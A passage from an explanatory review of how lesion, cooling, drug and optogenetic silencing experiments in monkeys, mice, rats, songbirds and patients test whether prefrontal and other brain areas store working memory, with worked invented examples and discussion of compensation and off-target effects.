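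Funahashi and colleagues removed cortex in and around the principal sulcus in four rhesus monkeys, in some cases first on one side of the brain and later on the other. Each half of the brain mainly handles the opposite half of the visual field. After a lesion on the left, the monkeys often looked in the wrong direction when the cue had been on the right. They had only mild trouble with cues on the left and little or none on control trials. A second lesion, on the other side, extended the deficit to the other half of the visual field.

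The lesions rarely had any effect at a delay of 1.5 seconds, but performance worsened steadily as the delay grew. The eye movements were as prompt and as fast as before surgery, except after one lesion that reached the frontal eye field, an area that helps control eye movements.

A scotoma is a blind patch in the visual field. Funahashi and colleagues called their result a mnemonic scotoma, meaning that the monkey could see targets in part of its visual field but couldn't remember them. They concluded that the lesioned cortex normally maintains a temporary memory trace.

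The main strength of this experiment is that it compared the two sides in the same monkey, in the same session, with the same delay and reward. Restlessness, poor motivation or general distractibility should have impaired performance on both sides. A lesion that affects the whole animal equally doesn't allow such a well-matched control. The one-sided deficit may also explain why earlier tests, in which monkeys could move their heads, had found no significant impairment unless both hemispheres had lesions. A monkey that can turn its head may be able to bring a location into the unaffected half of its visual field.

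The short delay is also a useful control. Trials with a visible target are easier in several ways, since the monkey can look straight at the target and needn't have noticed anything earlier. Like trials with longer delays, a trial with a 1.5-second delay has a brief cue, a wait with a steady gaze and an empty screen at the end. Monkeys that pass it must have taken in the cue.

But they may have taken it in weakly. A deficit that grows with the delay doesn't rule this out, as an example with invented numbers shows. In this example, a monkey needs a memory strength of at least 4 to choose correctly.

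| Memory | Strength at the start | After 1.5 seconds | After 3 seconds | After 6 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, halving every 8 seconds | 10 | 8.8 | 7.7 | 5.9 |
| Weakly encoded, halving every 8 seconds | 6 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Fully encoded but halving every 4 seconds | 10 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 3.5 |

The intact monkey succeeds at every delay. Both impaired monkeys succeed at 1.5 and 3 seconds and fail at 6, although only one has a store that loses information too quickly. The other encodes the cue weakly. An experimenter could tell them apart by showing the cue for longer. If that brought the weakly encoded memory back up to 10, that monkey would pass at 6 seconds. The monkey whose memory fades too quickly would still fail, because its memory already starts at full strength.

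Attention could also differ between the two sides. In *Representation of Attended Versus Remembered Locations in Prefrontal Cortex*, Lebedev, Messinger and colleagues (2004) recorded from prefrontal neurons while monkeys attended to one place and remembered another. Most of the neurons represented the attended place. They also re-examined an experiment in which a drug had temporarily shut down small parts of this cortex and produced mnemonic scotomas. Even after delays of 3 and 6 seconds, the monkeys had made the vast majority of their eye movements in the correct direction. The word "scotoma" means a blind patch, so it may exaggerate the loss.

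### Corrective eye movements

The evidence hardest to reconcile with the mnemonic scotoma comes from what monkeys do just after a mistake. Wajima and Sawaguchi collected it in an experiment they presented at a meeting in 2004, and Tsujimoto and Postle published it in 2012. Two macaques did the eye-movement task with 16 possible cue locations, in eight directions at two distances. The cue lasted half a second and the delay four seconds.

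Wajima and Sawaguchi injected the prefrontal cortex on one side with bicuculline. This drug blocks receptors for GABA, a chemical that some neurons use to inhibit others. Injections at 36 of 47 sites significantly impaired performance on delay trials. In an example session, the errors were almost entirely for locations on the side opposite the injection, and control trials with a visible cue were unaffected. Salt water injected at 12 of the 36 effective sites had no effect. Up to this point, the results closely resembled those from lesions.

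The monkeys earned water only if their first eye movement went to the right place, and earlier researchers had analyzed only that movement. Wajima and Sawaguchi also looked at the second. On most error trials, it went to the correct place, usually very soon after the first, even though it earned nothing. A monkey choosing at random from the 15 remaining places would have been right only about 7% of the time.

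The monkeys' first, wrong movements tended to land on one of the other possible targets, often the one that had mattered in the previous trial. This happened more when the previous target had been on the unaffected side. Tsujimoto and Postle concluded that the monkeys still remembered the cue but had trouble choosing between the current target and an old one, perhaps because the brain treated an achieved goal as unfinished. Their explanation is close to the failed inhibition account.

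The corrections show that the monkeys hadn't entirely lost the cue, but their memory of it may still have been damaged. Suppose that the current cue normally has a strength of 10 in memory, that the previous trial's cue still has a strength of 6, and that the drug halves the strength of every memory on the affected side. A current cue on that side falls to 5. If the previous cue was on the unaffected side, it stays at 6, so the monkey looks there first. When that fails, it tries the location of the next strongest memory, which is the correct one. If the previous cue was also on the affected side, it falls to 3, and the monkey goes to the correct place immediately.

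The drug in this example only weakens memories, yet the invented numbers reproduce the corrections, the pull of the previous trial and the difference between the two sides. Tsujimoto and Postle report that errors close to the correct place didn't increase, which counts against this explanation because a vaguer memory should produce more of them. However, a memory can weaken without becoming less exact, so this finding doesn't rule the explanation out.

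Very long gaps between trials could help distinguish weakened memory from trouble choosing between targets, because the old target would no longer compete with the new one. The experimenter could then lengthen the delay within each trial and see when the monkeys begin to fail. Monkeys that only have trouble choosing should perform as well as intact monkeys at every delay, while those with weakened memories should still fail sooner.

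It's also unclear how far the result applies to lesions. Bicuculline removes inhibition from neurons rather than silencing them, so they could send misleading signals, which neurons destroyed by a lesion can't do. Tsujimoto and Postle acknowledged this, and that they had neither run the experiment nor seen the raw data. They added that nobody knew exactly how far the drug had spread, and that many researchers had noticed monkeys breaking their gaze more often under it. The obvious next step is to look for corrective eye movements in monkeys with actual lesions.

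Funahashi replied in 2015 that neither the mnemonic scotoma nor the standard view of prefrontal activity needed to be reconsidered. He relied heavily on recordings from intact monkeys. Many prefrontal neurons stay active throughout the delay, and about 80% of this activity depends on the cue's location. Most of these neurons are most active for cues on the opposite side of the visual field, where lesions also cause errors. When a monkey makes a mistake, the activity is missing or stops early.

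He also tested whether the neurons were only preparing the coming movement. In one version of the task, the monkeys had to look 90 degrees clockwise from the cue, so the movement was not toward the cue. The activity matched the cue in 86% of cases and the movement in 13%.

This is good evidence that the area carries information about the cue, and it fits well with the lesion results. It doesn't show that no other area does so, or explain why monkeys with a disturbed prefrontal cortex so often find the right place on their second attempt. Tsujimoto and Sawaguchi had also found that neurons active during the delay are similarly active when the cue stays visible and the monkey just has to wait, so the activity isn't specific to memory. The most plausible reading is probably that the prefrontal cortex carries the cue and also helps choose which of several remembered places to act on, while other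 areas keep their own records.

A lesion experiment without eye movements supports the last part of this. *The Role of Prefrontal Cortex in Working Memory*, a short review, describes how Pasternak and colleagues had monkeys remember which way a cloud of dots was moving and compare it with a second cloud. After damage to the prefrontal cortex on one side, the monkeys had moderate trouble remembering motion they had seen on the opposite side. They did much worse when the second cloud appeared in a different place from the first. The second cloud's location shouldn't have mattered if the lesion had only erased the memory of the direction of motion. Pasternak and colleagues concluded that the prefrontal cortex helps an animal direct its attention and use information stored elsewhere.

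Failed inhibition doesn't explain everything either. In a card-sorting task adapted for macaques, monkeys with principal sulcus lesions were less likely than normal monkeys to repeat a correct choice once they knew the rule well. A general inability to suppress old responses should have made them more likely to repeat it.

### A lesion that impaired matching without a delay

A lesion can also cause a deficit in the condition that experimenters normally use as the control. Rushworth and colleagues (1997), in *Ventral prefrontal cortex is not essential for working memory*, studied the inferior convexity, a region below the principal sulcus. Other researchers had suggested that this region holds colours and shapes in memory, as the principal sulcus was thought to hold places.

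They trained six monkeys to associate visual patterns, with delays of up to 2 seconds, then removed part of the inferior convexity in three of them. Those three did the task as well as before. They also learned a new colour-matching task with delays of up to 2 seconds, and coped with delays of up to 8 seconds in versions of the pattern task.

Next, Rushworth and colleagues made larger lesions in the other three monkeys, which had served as the controls. These monkeys had severe difficulty relearning to match colours even when the sample stayed in view. Once they had relearned this, delays of up to 8 seconds caused no further impairment. If the lesions had removed a store for colours, the monkeys should have matched normally while the sample was visible and failed after it disappeared. Rushworth and colleagues suggested that the region matters more for attention and for selecting a stimulus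 than for memory. If they had tested these monkeys only with a delay, the deficit could have been mistaken for a loss of colour memory.

However, the three monkeys had practised matching until they could do it again before Rushworth and colleagues tested them with delays. During that practice, another part of the brain might have taken over some of the missing region's functions, including any storage. The first group makes this less likely, since those monkeys showed no deficit to recover from, but their lesions were smaller. With three monkeys in each group, a modest memory deficit could also have gone unnoticed.

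This result doesn't contradict Funahashi's, because the lesions were in a different place and the monkeys had to remember colours instead of locations. It does show that an area isn't necessarily a memory store just because it is in the prefrontal cortex or because damaging it impairs performance on a task with a delay.

### Patients with frontal damage

Researchers can't make lesions in people to test a theory, but they can study patients who have lost brain tissue through illness or surgery. In *Human Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex is not necessary for spatial working memory*, Mackey and colleagues (2016) gave such patients the eye-movement task from the monkey experiments. Patients with dorsolateral damage were as accurate as healthy people unless the damage reached the precentral sulcus, a groove further back in the frontal lobe. The study failed to repeat the monkey result even though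 the task was the same and the damaged area has the same name.

Some of the explanations have nothing to do with memory. The human area that has the same function as the monkey's principal sulcus may lie further back, in or near the precentral sulcus. People may do the task differently, for instance by describing the place to themselves in words, or the patients' brains may have reorganised between the damage and the test.

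Mackey and Curtis tested the last of these in *Distinct contributions by frontal and parietal cortices support working memory* (2017). They used magnetic pulses to disturb people's dorsolateral prefrontal cortex during the task, so the brain had no time to reorganise, and again found no effect. Pulses over the precentral sulcus and part of the parietal cortex impaired every subject. Mackey and Curtis concluded that reorganisation could not explain the patients' good performance.

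The effect at the other sites shows that the pulses could disrupt memory when they hit the right area. But a pulse disturbs an area without removing it, and the dorsolateral cortex might tolerate a disturbance of that size. The experiment also can't rule out redundancy, since a second store could take over immediately. Together, the two null results make it unlikely that this area is the only human store for remembered places, but neither rules out some storage there.

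Other patients fit the pattern less well. One group had damage to the dorsolateral cortex on one side but a healthy frontal eye field. Their eye movements to remembered places varied more in length than normal. This happened on both sides of the visual field, so it wasn't a mnemonic scotoma. These patients also looked towards a target more often than normal when they were supposed to look away from it, as would be expected if they had a problem with inhibition.

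Even the patients who did badly in Mackey's study may have remembered the cue. *Neither Cholinergic Nor Dopaminergic Enhancement Improve Spatial Working Memory Precision in Humans*, a later study of drugs and memory, notes that patients with damage to the precentral sulcus typically followed an inaccurate eye movement with a corrective one. This closely resembles the behavior of Wajima and Sawaguchi's monkeys, and again suggests trouble controlling the response as well as, or instead of, a lost memory. Unlike the monkeys, these patients had lost tissue, so the effects of a drug can't explain their behavior.

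Dogs and cats also differ, as people and monkeys do. Teuber noted that lesions in a corresponding part of the frontal lobe severely impair delayed response in dogs but have mild and inconsistent effects in cats. A result in one species is therefore little more than a reason to test another.

### What permanent lesions can't separate

In all the rival explanations of Jacobsen's result, the prefrontal cortex supports memory rather than storing it. It might protect a memory stored elsewhere from distraction, strengthen the cue as it comes in, or choose between an old memory and a new one. As with the robot's power supply, repeating the same test wouldn't show whether the removed part stored the memory or supported it. Researchers have made progress since 1936 by changing the task. They have darkened the room, compared the two sides of the visual field, or recorded where the animal looks next.

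Even in a well-designed task, a permanent lesion is present when the cue appears, during the delay, when the monkey responds and between trials. If the monkey makes an error, its score doesn't show in which of these periods the missing tissue mattered.

A lesion also affects parts of the brain outside the damaged area. Teuber noted that the prefrontal cortex receives indirect input from all the major senses and sends signals back to most of the same systems, so removing it deprives those systems of those signals. Suppose that a visual area stores the cue but needs a steady signal from the prefrontal cortex to keep it for more than a second or two. A prefrontal lesion would then cause the deficit that Funahashi and colleagues found, even though the visual area that stores the cue was physically intact.

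Over the following months, the rest of the brain can change as well. Malkova, Alvarado and Bachevalier studied this in monkeys that had received lesions soon after birth. The monkeys saw an object and had to learn the rule that, after a delay, they should choose a different one. In adults, damage to either the inferior convexity or the orbital frontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobe, impairs performance on this task. Infants with the same damage did better, at least in the end.

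| Region damaged soon after birth | At 3 months | At 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Inferior convexity | Unimpaired | Unimpaired |
| Orbital frontal cortex | Impaired | Recovered |
| Both | Impaired | Impaired |

The second group had a deficit at three months but had recovered by two years. Testing these monkeys only at two years would have suggested that the orbital frontal cortex isn't needed to learn the rule. Malkova and colleagues proposed that the inferior convexity had taken over its function, since monkeys that had lost both regions didn't recover.

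That explanation is reasonable, but monkeys with both lesions had also lost more tissue, and the amount of damage alone might have prevented recovery. A group with damage to the orbital frontal cortex and an unrelated area of similar size would test this. A more direct test would be to remove the inferior convexity from monkeys that had already recovered. If it had taken over the lost function, they should lose the ability again, while monkeys whose only earlier lesion was in another region should not.

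Adult monkeys with principal sulcus lesions have a severe and lasting deficit, so any reorganisation in their brains isn't enough to restore delayed response. But it could still change the kind of errors they make. A monkey tested months after surgery may have learned to rely on whatever information it has left, such as the place where it last found food. Its errors would then look like a failure of inhibition, even if the lesion had damaged a memory store and the monkey had only later learned to return to old places. To find out, an experimenter would have to check whether the monkey preferred old places from the first trials after surgery.

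## Temporary and timed disruption in animals

Temporarily silencing part of an animal's brain, for an hour or for a second, lets researchers compare the animal's impaired performance with its own normal performance. Comparing three lesioned monkeys with three intact ones is rougher, because monkeys differ in skill and surgeons never remove exactly the same tissue twice. Performance should also return to normal once the silenced area recovers, so each session can include a restoration test.

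Some reversible methods are fast enough for a researcher to silence an area during just one part of a trial, such as while the cue is present, during the delay, or when the animal responds. Jacobsen couldn't do this with his lesions, which is partly why people still argue about them. If silencing begins after the cue has gone and the animal then chooses wrongly, it probably didn't fail to take in the cue, because the area was working normally when the cue appeared.

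### Ways to silence part of a brain

Cooling is one of the older methods. Nerve cells pass on fewer signals when they are cold, so an experimenter can rest a small metal pot on the membrane over the brain and pump cold alcohol through it to cool the cortex underneath to 15–20 °C. The cooling takes several minutes and affects everything under the pot.

A drug can reach deeper areas. Muscimol, for example, activates the GABA receptors that bicuculline blocks, and so stops nearby neurons from firing. It spreads from the tip of the needle, and its effect usually lasts for hours.

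Silencing with light is much faster. Researchers breed mice whose inhibitory neurons make channelrhodopsin, a protein that excites a cell when blue light reaches it. A laser shining through the skull makes these neurons fire, and they shut down their neighbours. In *Flow of Cortical Activity Underlying a Tactile Decision in Mice* (2014), Guo, Li and colleagues found that a laser at moderate power cut the activity of the neurons that carry signals out of the area by 87%. Silencing took full effect in about 17 milliseconds and wore off about 124 milliseconds after the light went out. The effect fell to half its strength about a millimetre from the centre of the beam.

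In genetic silencing, researchers select neurons by type. They insert a gene that stops those neurons from sending signals, sometimes permanently, or one that makes them respond to an otherwise inactive drug, which typically silences them for hours.

| Method | Time to start and stop | What it silences |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Minutes | Everything in a patch of cortex |
| Drug injection | Minutes to start, hours to stop | Everything near the needle |
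| Light | A fraction of a second | Neurons within about a millimetre, more at high power |
| Genetic silencing | Hours, or permanent | A chosen type of neuron |

Only silencing with light is fast enough to disrupt a cue period without also disrupting a delay that begins a second later. But a mouse's brain is small, and *The Spatial Extent of Optogenetic Silencing in Transgenic Mice Expressing Channelrhodopsin* reports that inhibition can spread beyond the target area even when the light is dim. Neurons can also fire in a burst when the light goes off. If an experimenter silences an area during the cue, the burst could fall in the delay and disrupt a memory held in that area, and the experimenter would attribute the effect to the wrong period. The mouse might also see the flash. In *Contextual gating of whisker-evoked responses by frontal cortex supports flexible decision making*, the laser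 therefore faded out over 100 milliseconds and a blue lamp stayed on throughout, so that the mice couldn't tell which trials included silencing.

### Cooling the prefrontal cortex during a memory test for sounds

Earlier researchers had found that cooling or damaging the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex impairs monkeys on tasks that require remembering a place. Plakke, Kevelson and colleagues (2025), in *Inactivation of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex During Auditory Working Memory*, asked whether cooling also impairs memory for sounds. They used two 19-year-old macaques that already knew the task. A monkey heard a sound, such as a grunt, a spoken word or a hammer, and waited for about a second. It then had to press a button when it heard the same sound again. On half the trials a different sound came first, and the monkey had to keep waiting without pressing the button.

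Each cooling session had about 100 trials at normal temperature, then about 100 with cooling. A monkey might do worse in the second block just because it was tired or no longer thirsty, so Plakke and colleagues also ran sessions in which the pots stayed warm throughout.

| | First block | Second block |
|---|---|---|
| Monkey 1, cooled in the second block | 82.5% | 76% |
| Monkey 1, warm throughout | 85% | 88% |
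| Monkey 2, cooled in the second block | 70% | 68% |
| Monkey 2, warm throughout | 70% | 68% |

Neither monkey's score fell significantly with cooling. The second monkey scored the same during cooling as at the end of a warm session. The first monkey's result is less clear, because its 12 cooling sessions are compatible with anything from a small gain to a loss of about 15 points. Since its score rose by 3 points in the warm sessions, the estimated loss from cooling is (82.5 − 76) − (85 − 88) = 9.5 points, which could be a real effect.

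But this monkey may not have lost its memory of the sounds. During cooling it looked away from the screen about 40 times per block, compared with 10 times in the warm block before, so its attention or motivation may have slipped. Plakke and colleagues also discarded cooling sessions that began with a low score, which tends to make the first block look better than the second even if cooling has no effect. Finally, after they destroyed much of the same area with acid injections, the first monkey scored 89% and the second 74%, and neither score differed significantly from that monkey's scores in the warm sessions.

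The same laboratory had earlier impaired monkeys' memory for sounds by cooling the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which lies lower down. So the method can produce a deficit in this kind of task, and the two areas probably contribute differently to it. But a delay of about a second is a weak test of storage, because even the lesions that impaired memory for places in Funahashi's monkeys rarely had any effect at 1.5 seconds. The acid also spared some of the deepest cortex in the principal sulcus. The result is good evidence that monkeys can remember a sound for about a second without most of this area, but it doesn't show whether they could remember it for ten.

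### Silencing during the cue, the delay or the response

Guo and colleagues used light to find out which parts of a mouse's cortex matter at each stage of a trial. The mouse had its head fixed in place and could feel with only one whisker. A pole came within the whisker's reach for 1.3 seconds, either towards the front or towards the back, and then moved away. The mouse had to wait another 1.3 seconds for a sound, then lick the right spout if the pole had been at the back or the left spout if it had been at the front.

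They tested 55 sites across the top of the brain in six mice, over 53,190 trials. In three quarters of the trials, the laser silenced one randomly chosen site, either while the pole was in reach or during the delay. Silenced and normal trials came in random order, so tiredness couldn't explain a difference between them, whereas it could when Plakke and colleagues cooled the brain in the second half of a session.

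Silencing most sites made no detectable difference, but two areas stood out. One was the barrel cortex, which receives touch signals from the whiskers. In a larger group of 15 mice, silencing it while the pole was in reach lowered scores by about 30 points on trials with the pole at the back, but hardly affected trials with the pole at the front, where the whisker seldom touched anything. The mice had apparently learned to lick right if they felt the pole and left if they didn't. Silencing the barrel cortex during the delay had a much smaller effect.

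The other was the anterior lateral motor cortex, or ALM, an area at the front of the brain that helps control licking. Silencing it had its strongest effect during the delay. When Guo and colleagues silenced the left ALM, mice licked left more often, so they did worse on trials that called for a right lick and better on trials that called for a left one. Silencing the right ALM had the opposite effect. An average over both kinds of trial could easily hide this bias, because the losses and gains might largely cancel out.

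Three more mice learned the reverse rule, licking left when the pole was at the back. Silencing the barrel cortex still made them fail when the pole was at the back, even though the correct response was now to lick left. Silencing the left ALM still made them lick left, even though this was now the response for the back position. The barrel cortex therefore seems to matter for feeling the pole, and ALM for choosing which way to lick.

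Recordings of single neurons were consistent with this. On trials when the mouse made a mistake, neurons in the barrel cortex still tended to reflect where the pole had been, while neurons in ALM reflected the side the mouse was about to lick. During the delay, ALM seems to carry a plan for the response more than a memory of the pole. Funahashi found a different kind of delayed control in monkeys, whose prefrontal activity mostly followed the cue even when they had to look somewhere else. The rule never changed within a session, so the mice could plan the lick as soon as they had felt the pole and then had no need to remember its position.

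The silencing probably didn't simply stop the mice from feeling or licking. Silencing the barrel cortex didn't change how they moved their whisker or how often it touched the pole, and silencing ALM didn't change how quickly they licked. The laser had no effect on mice without the added gene.

The kind of error an animal makes can also change with the timing of the disruption. In *The role of forelimb motor cortex areas in goal directed action*, mice felt a vibration, waited, and then moved a joystick in response. The experimenters silenced two forelimb motor areas.

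| When the two areas were silent | Did the mice still respond? | Effect on their choices |
|---|---|---|
| During the vibration | Yes, as often as usual | More wrong choices |
| During the delay | Yes, as often as usual | More wrong choices |
| During the response | In only 38.6% of trials | Not the main problem |

A lesion of both areas would have produced all these effects at once. If the mice could hardly move the joystick, the experimenter would have learned very little about how they chose a direction. When silencing was confined to the delay, the areas recovered enough for the mice to respond, and the experimenter could see the effect on choice.

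It is also useful to silence an area before the cue, when the area can't yet be storing it. The design described in *Rapid suppression and sustained activation of distinct cortical regions* divides a trial into four periods, the first of which ends before the mouse feels anything with its whisker. If silencing the area in that first period impairs performance as much as silencing it during the delay, the experimenter should suspect a lingering side effect.

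### When one hemisphere restores the other

A brain area silenced partway through the delay can recover its activity before the animal responds. In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) silenced the premotor cortex, the region that prepares movements and includes ALM, while mice prepared one of two movements, and recorded its neurons. After they silenced a large part of it in one hemisphere, the activity soon returned to the pattern for the movement the mouse had been preparing. When they silenced both hemispheres, the difference between the patterns for the two movements did not return.

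The information returned only when one premotor hemisphere was left undisturbed, so that hemisphere must have supplied it. If the information had come from elsewhere, such as the barrel cortex, it should also have returned after both hemispheres were silenced. The first result therefore does not show that the silenced hemisphere was irrelevant, even though silencing it briefly made no lasting difference. Li and colleagues then cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain, and found that each hemisphere could maintain its preparatory activity on its own.

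This is redundancy, as in the invented robot with stores A and B, except that here each store also repairs the other. Recording during recovery reveals much more than comparing scores, because the experimenter can see the information disappear from one side and return.

Guo and colleagues found a clear bias after silencing ALM on just one side, probably because the silencing covered the delay and left the other hemisphere almost no time to restore the plan before the mouse had to lick. If the silencing had ended halfway through the delay, the bias should have been smaller. To test for redundancy, an experimenter should therefore vary when the silencing ends as well as which parts of the brain it affects.

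Li and colleagues' result doesn't rule out a third store. Another area might keep the plan without sending it back to the premotor cortex, and recordings from the premotor cortex alone wouldn't reveal that store.

*Superior colliculus bidirectionally modulates choice activity in frontal cortex* reports that silencing one side of the superior colliculus early in the delay left a lasting bias in ALM. The colliculus is a midbrain area that helps to direct movements, and it exchanges signals with ALM. If the two areas kept the choice independently, ALM should have recovered quickly from such a brief disturbance. The colliculus can evidently push the rest of the network towards one choice, and the network doesn't correct this the way one premotor hemisphere corrects the other.

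Silencing one side can also cause a bias that hides a memory deficit. *A cortico-collicular pathway for motor planning in a memory-dependent perceptual decision task* reports that disrupting signals from the frontal cortex to the superior colliculus on one side pushed animals towards one response but didn't make their choices depend any less on the stimulus. Disrupting the signals on both sides did reduce that dependence, and the size of the effect depended on the demand on memory. The experimenters suggest that the large bias in the one-sided test may have hidden a subtler loss, or that the intact side may have compensated.

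### An area that matters only during learning

A silencing test in a well-trained animal may miss an area that was essential a few weeks earlier. *The delay period activity in medial prefrontal cortex contributes to learning* (Liu Ding, Gu Xiaowei, Zhu Jia and colleagues, Institute of Neuroscience, 2014) describes an experiment in which mice had to remember a smell across a delay. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex during the delay mattered while the mice were learning the task but not after they had mastered it. The mice did better when neurons there distinguished the smells better during the delay.

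The medial prefrontal cortex may have stored the smell at first, with another area taking over as the mice practised. Or it may never have been the main store, and its activity helped the mice discover that they had to remember the smell. Giving trained mice a new pair of smells could separate these explanations. If the prefrontal cortex stores any smell the mice haven't practised with, silencing it should impair their performance again. If it helps them discover the rule, silencing it should have little effect, since the rule is the same.

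The trained mice must have stored the smell somewhere, and a later paper from the same group, *Active information maintenance in working memory by a sensory cortex*, points to the anterior piriform cortex, an area that processes smells. When Zhang and colleagues silenced it with light during the delay, the mice did worse on every task tested. Its neurons also carried information about the smell throughout the delay, even when the mice had to do a second, distracting task before it ended. Together, the silencing and the recordings suggest that this area stores the smell rather than just supporting storage elsewhere.

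The point about training applies to most of the experiments in this field. Guo and colleagues' mice needed about three weeks to learn their task. Plakke and colleagues trained their monkeys for 7 to 13 months before cooling any part of the brain, and the monkeys had done a version of the task years before. The monkeys' dorsolateral prefrontal cortex might have mattered more when the task was new. The simulated prey's short-term memory was probably a simpler case of this.

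### Compensation over days and weeks

Brief silencing leaves an animal little time to compensate, but repeating it every day gives the animal a chance to adapt. In *Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex*, mice moved their eyes towards a visible target. Silencing part of the frontal cortex on one side severely impaired movements towards the opposite side on the first day. Over the following days, the mice recovered normal eye movements despite the same silencing. An average over the whole experiment would have made the area look less important than it was at the start. Experimenters should therefore report the first session separately or keep the sessions short.

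Compensation after a lesion can take weeks. *Functional reorganisation and recovery following cortical lesions*, a preliminary study, removed the left principal sulcus in macaques. The monkeys got worse at recognising a sample after a delay, and signals in different parts of the frontal lobes became less correlated. After about eight weeks, the monkeys had improved and most of the correlation had returned. After a second lesion, on the right, the monkeys recovered only weakly and the correlation didn't return.

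The right side may well have taken over from the left over several weeks, as one premotor hemisphere restored the other in mice within fractions of a second. But the amount of damage alone could explain the poor recovery, as with the infant monkeys that lost two prefrontal regions.

A reversible method allows a much better test, because the experimenter can wait until the animal has recovered and then silence the part suspected of taking over. *Optogenetically stimulating intact rat corticospinal tract post-stroke restores motor control* reports such a test. After a stroke on one side of the brain, some rats learned to grasp again, and neurons on the undamaged side had grown new connections to the affected limb. Silencing those neurons with light removed much of the recovered ability but did not affect grasping in rats that had undergone a sham operation.

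Without the sham-operated rats, the experiment could not rule out that every rat needs these neurons for grasping. The sham-operated rats could grasp without the neurons, so the injured rats must have come to depend on them after the stroke. The experiment did not test memory, but the same design would suit monkeys that recover after a prefrontal lesion.

### Skills that survive a lesion but not sudden silencing

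Researchers often prefer sudden silencing to lesions because compensation makes a lesion look less harmful than it was. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, found that sudden silencing can mislead in the other direction, by making the silenced area look more important to a behavior than it is.

Otchy and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Each rat developed its own precise sequence of paw movements to get the timing right. Earlier work had shown that rats could still do this after losing their motor cortex. But when they injected muscimol into the motor cortex of five trained rats, the rats' timing got much worse and their paw movements became irregular. Stimulating the motor cortex with light also disrupted the skill, even though the stimulation was too weak to make a resting rat move.

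One of the rats had lost the skill when a small dose of muscimol silenced part of its motor cortex for a few hours. The researchers later destroyed this rat's motor cortex. Ten days after the operation, on its first day back at the lever, the rat still performed as it had before the operation.

The same thing happened in zebra finches. A male learns a song that he repeats in almost the same form for life. An area called HVC is thought to produce its timing, and a smaller area called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC. When Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on both sides, the birds sang normally as soon as they resumed singing two days later. When they silenced Nif with muscimol, the birds sang within 20 minutes, but their songs had degraded into something like the babbling of a young bird. The same dose injected closer to HVC didn't disrupt the song, so the effect wasn't just due to the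 drug leaking into HVC.

Otchy and colleagues explain this by what happens to the area downstream. Suppose that HVC works like a chain in which each neuron sets off the next, and that a neuron fires when it receives at least 10 units of input. It gets 8 from the previous neuron and 4 from Nif, which makes 12. Without Nif it gets only 8, so it stays silent, the chain stops and so does the song. But neurons tend to become more excitable when their activity drops. If this one lowers its threshold to 7 over the next day or two, the previous neuron can set it off alone. The bird then sings its old song without Nif, because the chain stored the song all along. (These numbers are invented, but Otchy and colleagues' computer model works in much the same way.)

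To check this, they recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of Nif, HVC activity dropped at once, then recovered over hours and days. Some of the first songs after the lesion were badly degraded. Others broke off early or ran slowly, as the model predicts when activity has difficulty continuing along the chain. By the second day, the songs were back to normal. HVC changed less in birds that lost less of Nif, so the electric current used for the lesion probably did not cause the changes by itself.

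The evidence from the birds is strong. Practice can't explain the recovery after the lesions on both sides, since those birds hadn't sung in between. It is also unlikely that a different area learned to produce exactly the same song in two days. The evidence from the rats is less complete, because nobody had yet identified the circuits that store the lever-pressing skill. Otchy and colleagues could show that the skill recovered, but not what had happened downstream while it was missing.

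A brain area is permissive if a behaviour needs its activity at the time but gets no essential information from it, and instructive if it supplies information that the rest of the system lacks. Nif is permissive for an adult bird's song, much as the power supply is for a robot's memory circuit, except that the bird soon adjusts and can sing without Nif. Nif may still be instructive for other things, and there is evidence that young birds need it to learn a song by imitation.

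Reardon (2015), in *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, reports that Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of controlling neurons with light, wasn't surprised that temporary and permanent disruption had different effects. He pointed out that the brain works on several time scales, and that any one kind of manipulation may show only part of what is happening. That seems right, but experimenters still have to work out which part each manipulation shows.

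### Telling an off-target effect from a real contribution

None of the skills that Otchy and colleagues studied required an animal to remember a cue, but the same problem could easily arise in a delayed response task. Suppose that area B stores the cue and depends on steady input from area A. If an experimenter silences A during the delay, B may lose the cue, and the animal will fail only when it needs to remember. Restricting the silencing to the delay doesn't rule this out, because B fails while A is silent.

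Several further tests could help to distinguish the two cases.

| Test | If A carries the cue | If A only keeps B working |
|---|---|---|
| Record from A during a normal delay | Its activity differs between cues | It may be the same for every cue |
| Record from B while A is silent | B may keep working but lack the cue | B's activity drops or becomes disorderly |
| Replace A's output with steady stimulation | The deficit remains | The behaviour recovers |
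| Destroy A and test days later, without practice | The deficit remains, unless another part has a copy | The behaviour recovers |

Otchy and colleagues used the lesion test, which is easy to overinterpret. Recovery after a lesion could mean that the area was only permissive, or that another part of the brain learned to perform its function. To distinguish these, they withheld practice and checked whether the old movements came back in detail. This works well for a song, which is long and different in every bird, but much less well for a choice between left and right, because any store that took over would produce the same lick or turn.

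Combining cooling with a permanent lesion helps in interpreting the results from Plakke and colleagues' first monkey. It looked away from the screen much more often when cooling began, but its looks away didn't stay high after the lesion. If the area were needed to keep the monkey's eyes on the task, the lesion should have had at least as large an effect. Sudden cooling could have temporarily affected other areas, or the monkey could have happened to be bored in those sessions. The second monkey showed the opposite pattern, looking away more often after the lesion but not during cooling, and it is hard to conclude more from two animals.

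In mice, the bias towards left licks after silencing the left ALM is fairly weak evidence on its own that ALM stores a plan, because the same bias would appear if the left ALM merely kept some other area ready to produce right licks. Recordings provide stronger evidence. ALM's activity during the delay differs according to the coming lick, follows the mouse's choice even when that choice is wrong, and returns to the correct pattern after one hemisphere is disturbed. An area that only supplied steady background input would do none of these things. ALM may still merely reflect a choice that another area keeps. Pushing ALM's activity towards the opposite choice during the delay and seeing which way the mouse licks would test this.

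## Changing what is stored

Once the junction robot has passed a lamp on the left and the lamp is out of range, erasing the stored side should make the robot guess, turning right about half the time. Changing the stored side from "left" to "right" should make it turn right nearly every time. Many faults can make a robot guess, but very few can make it reliably choose the wrong side.

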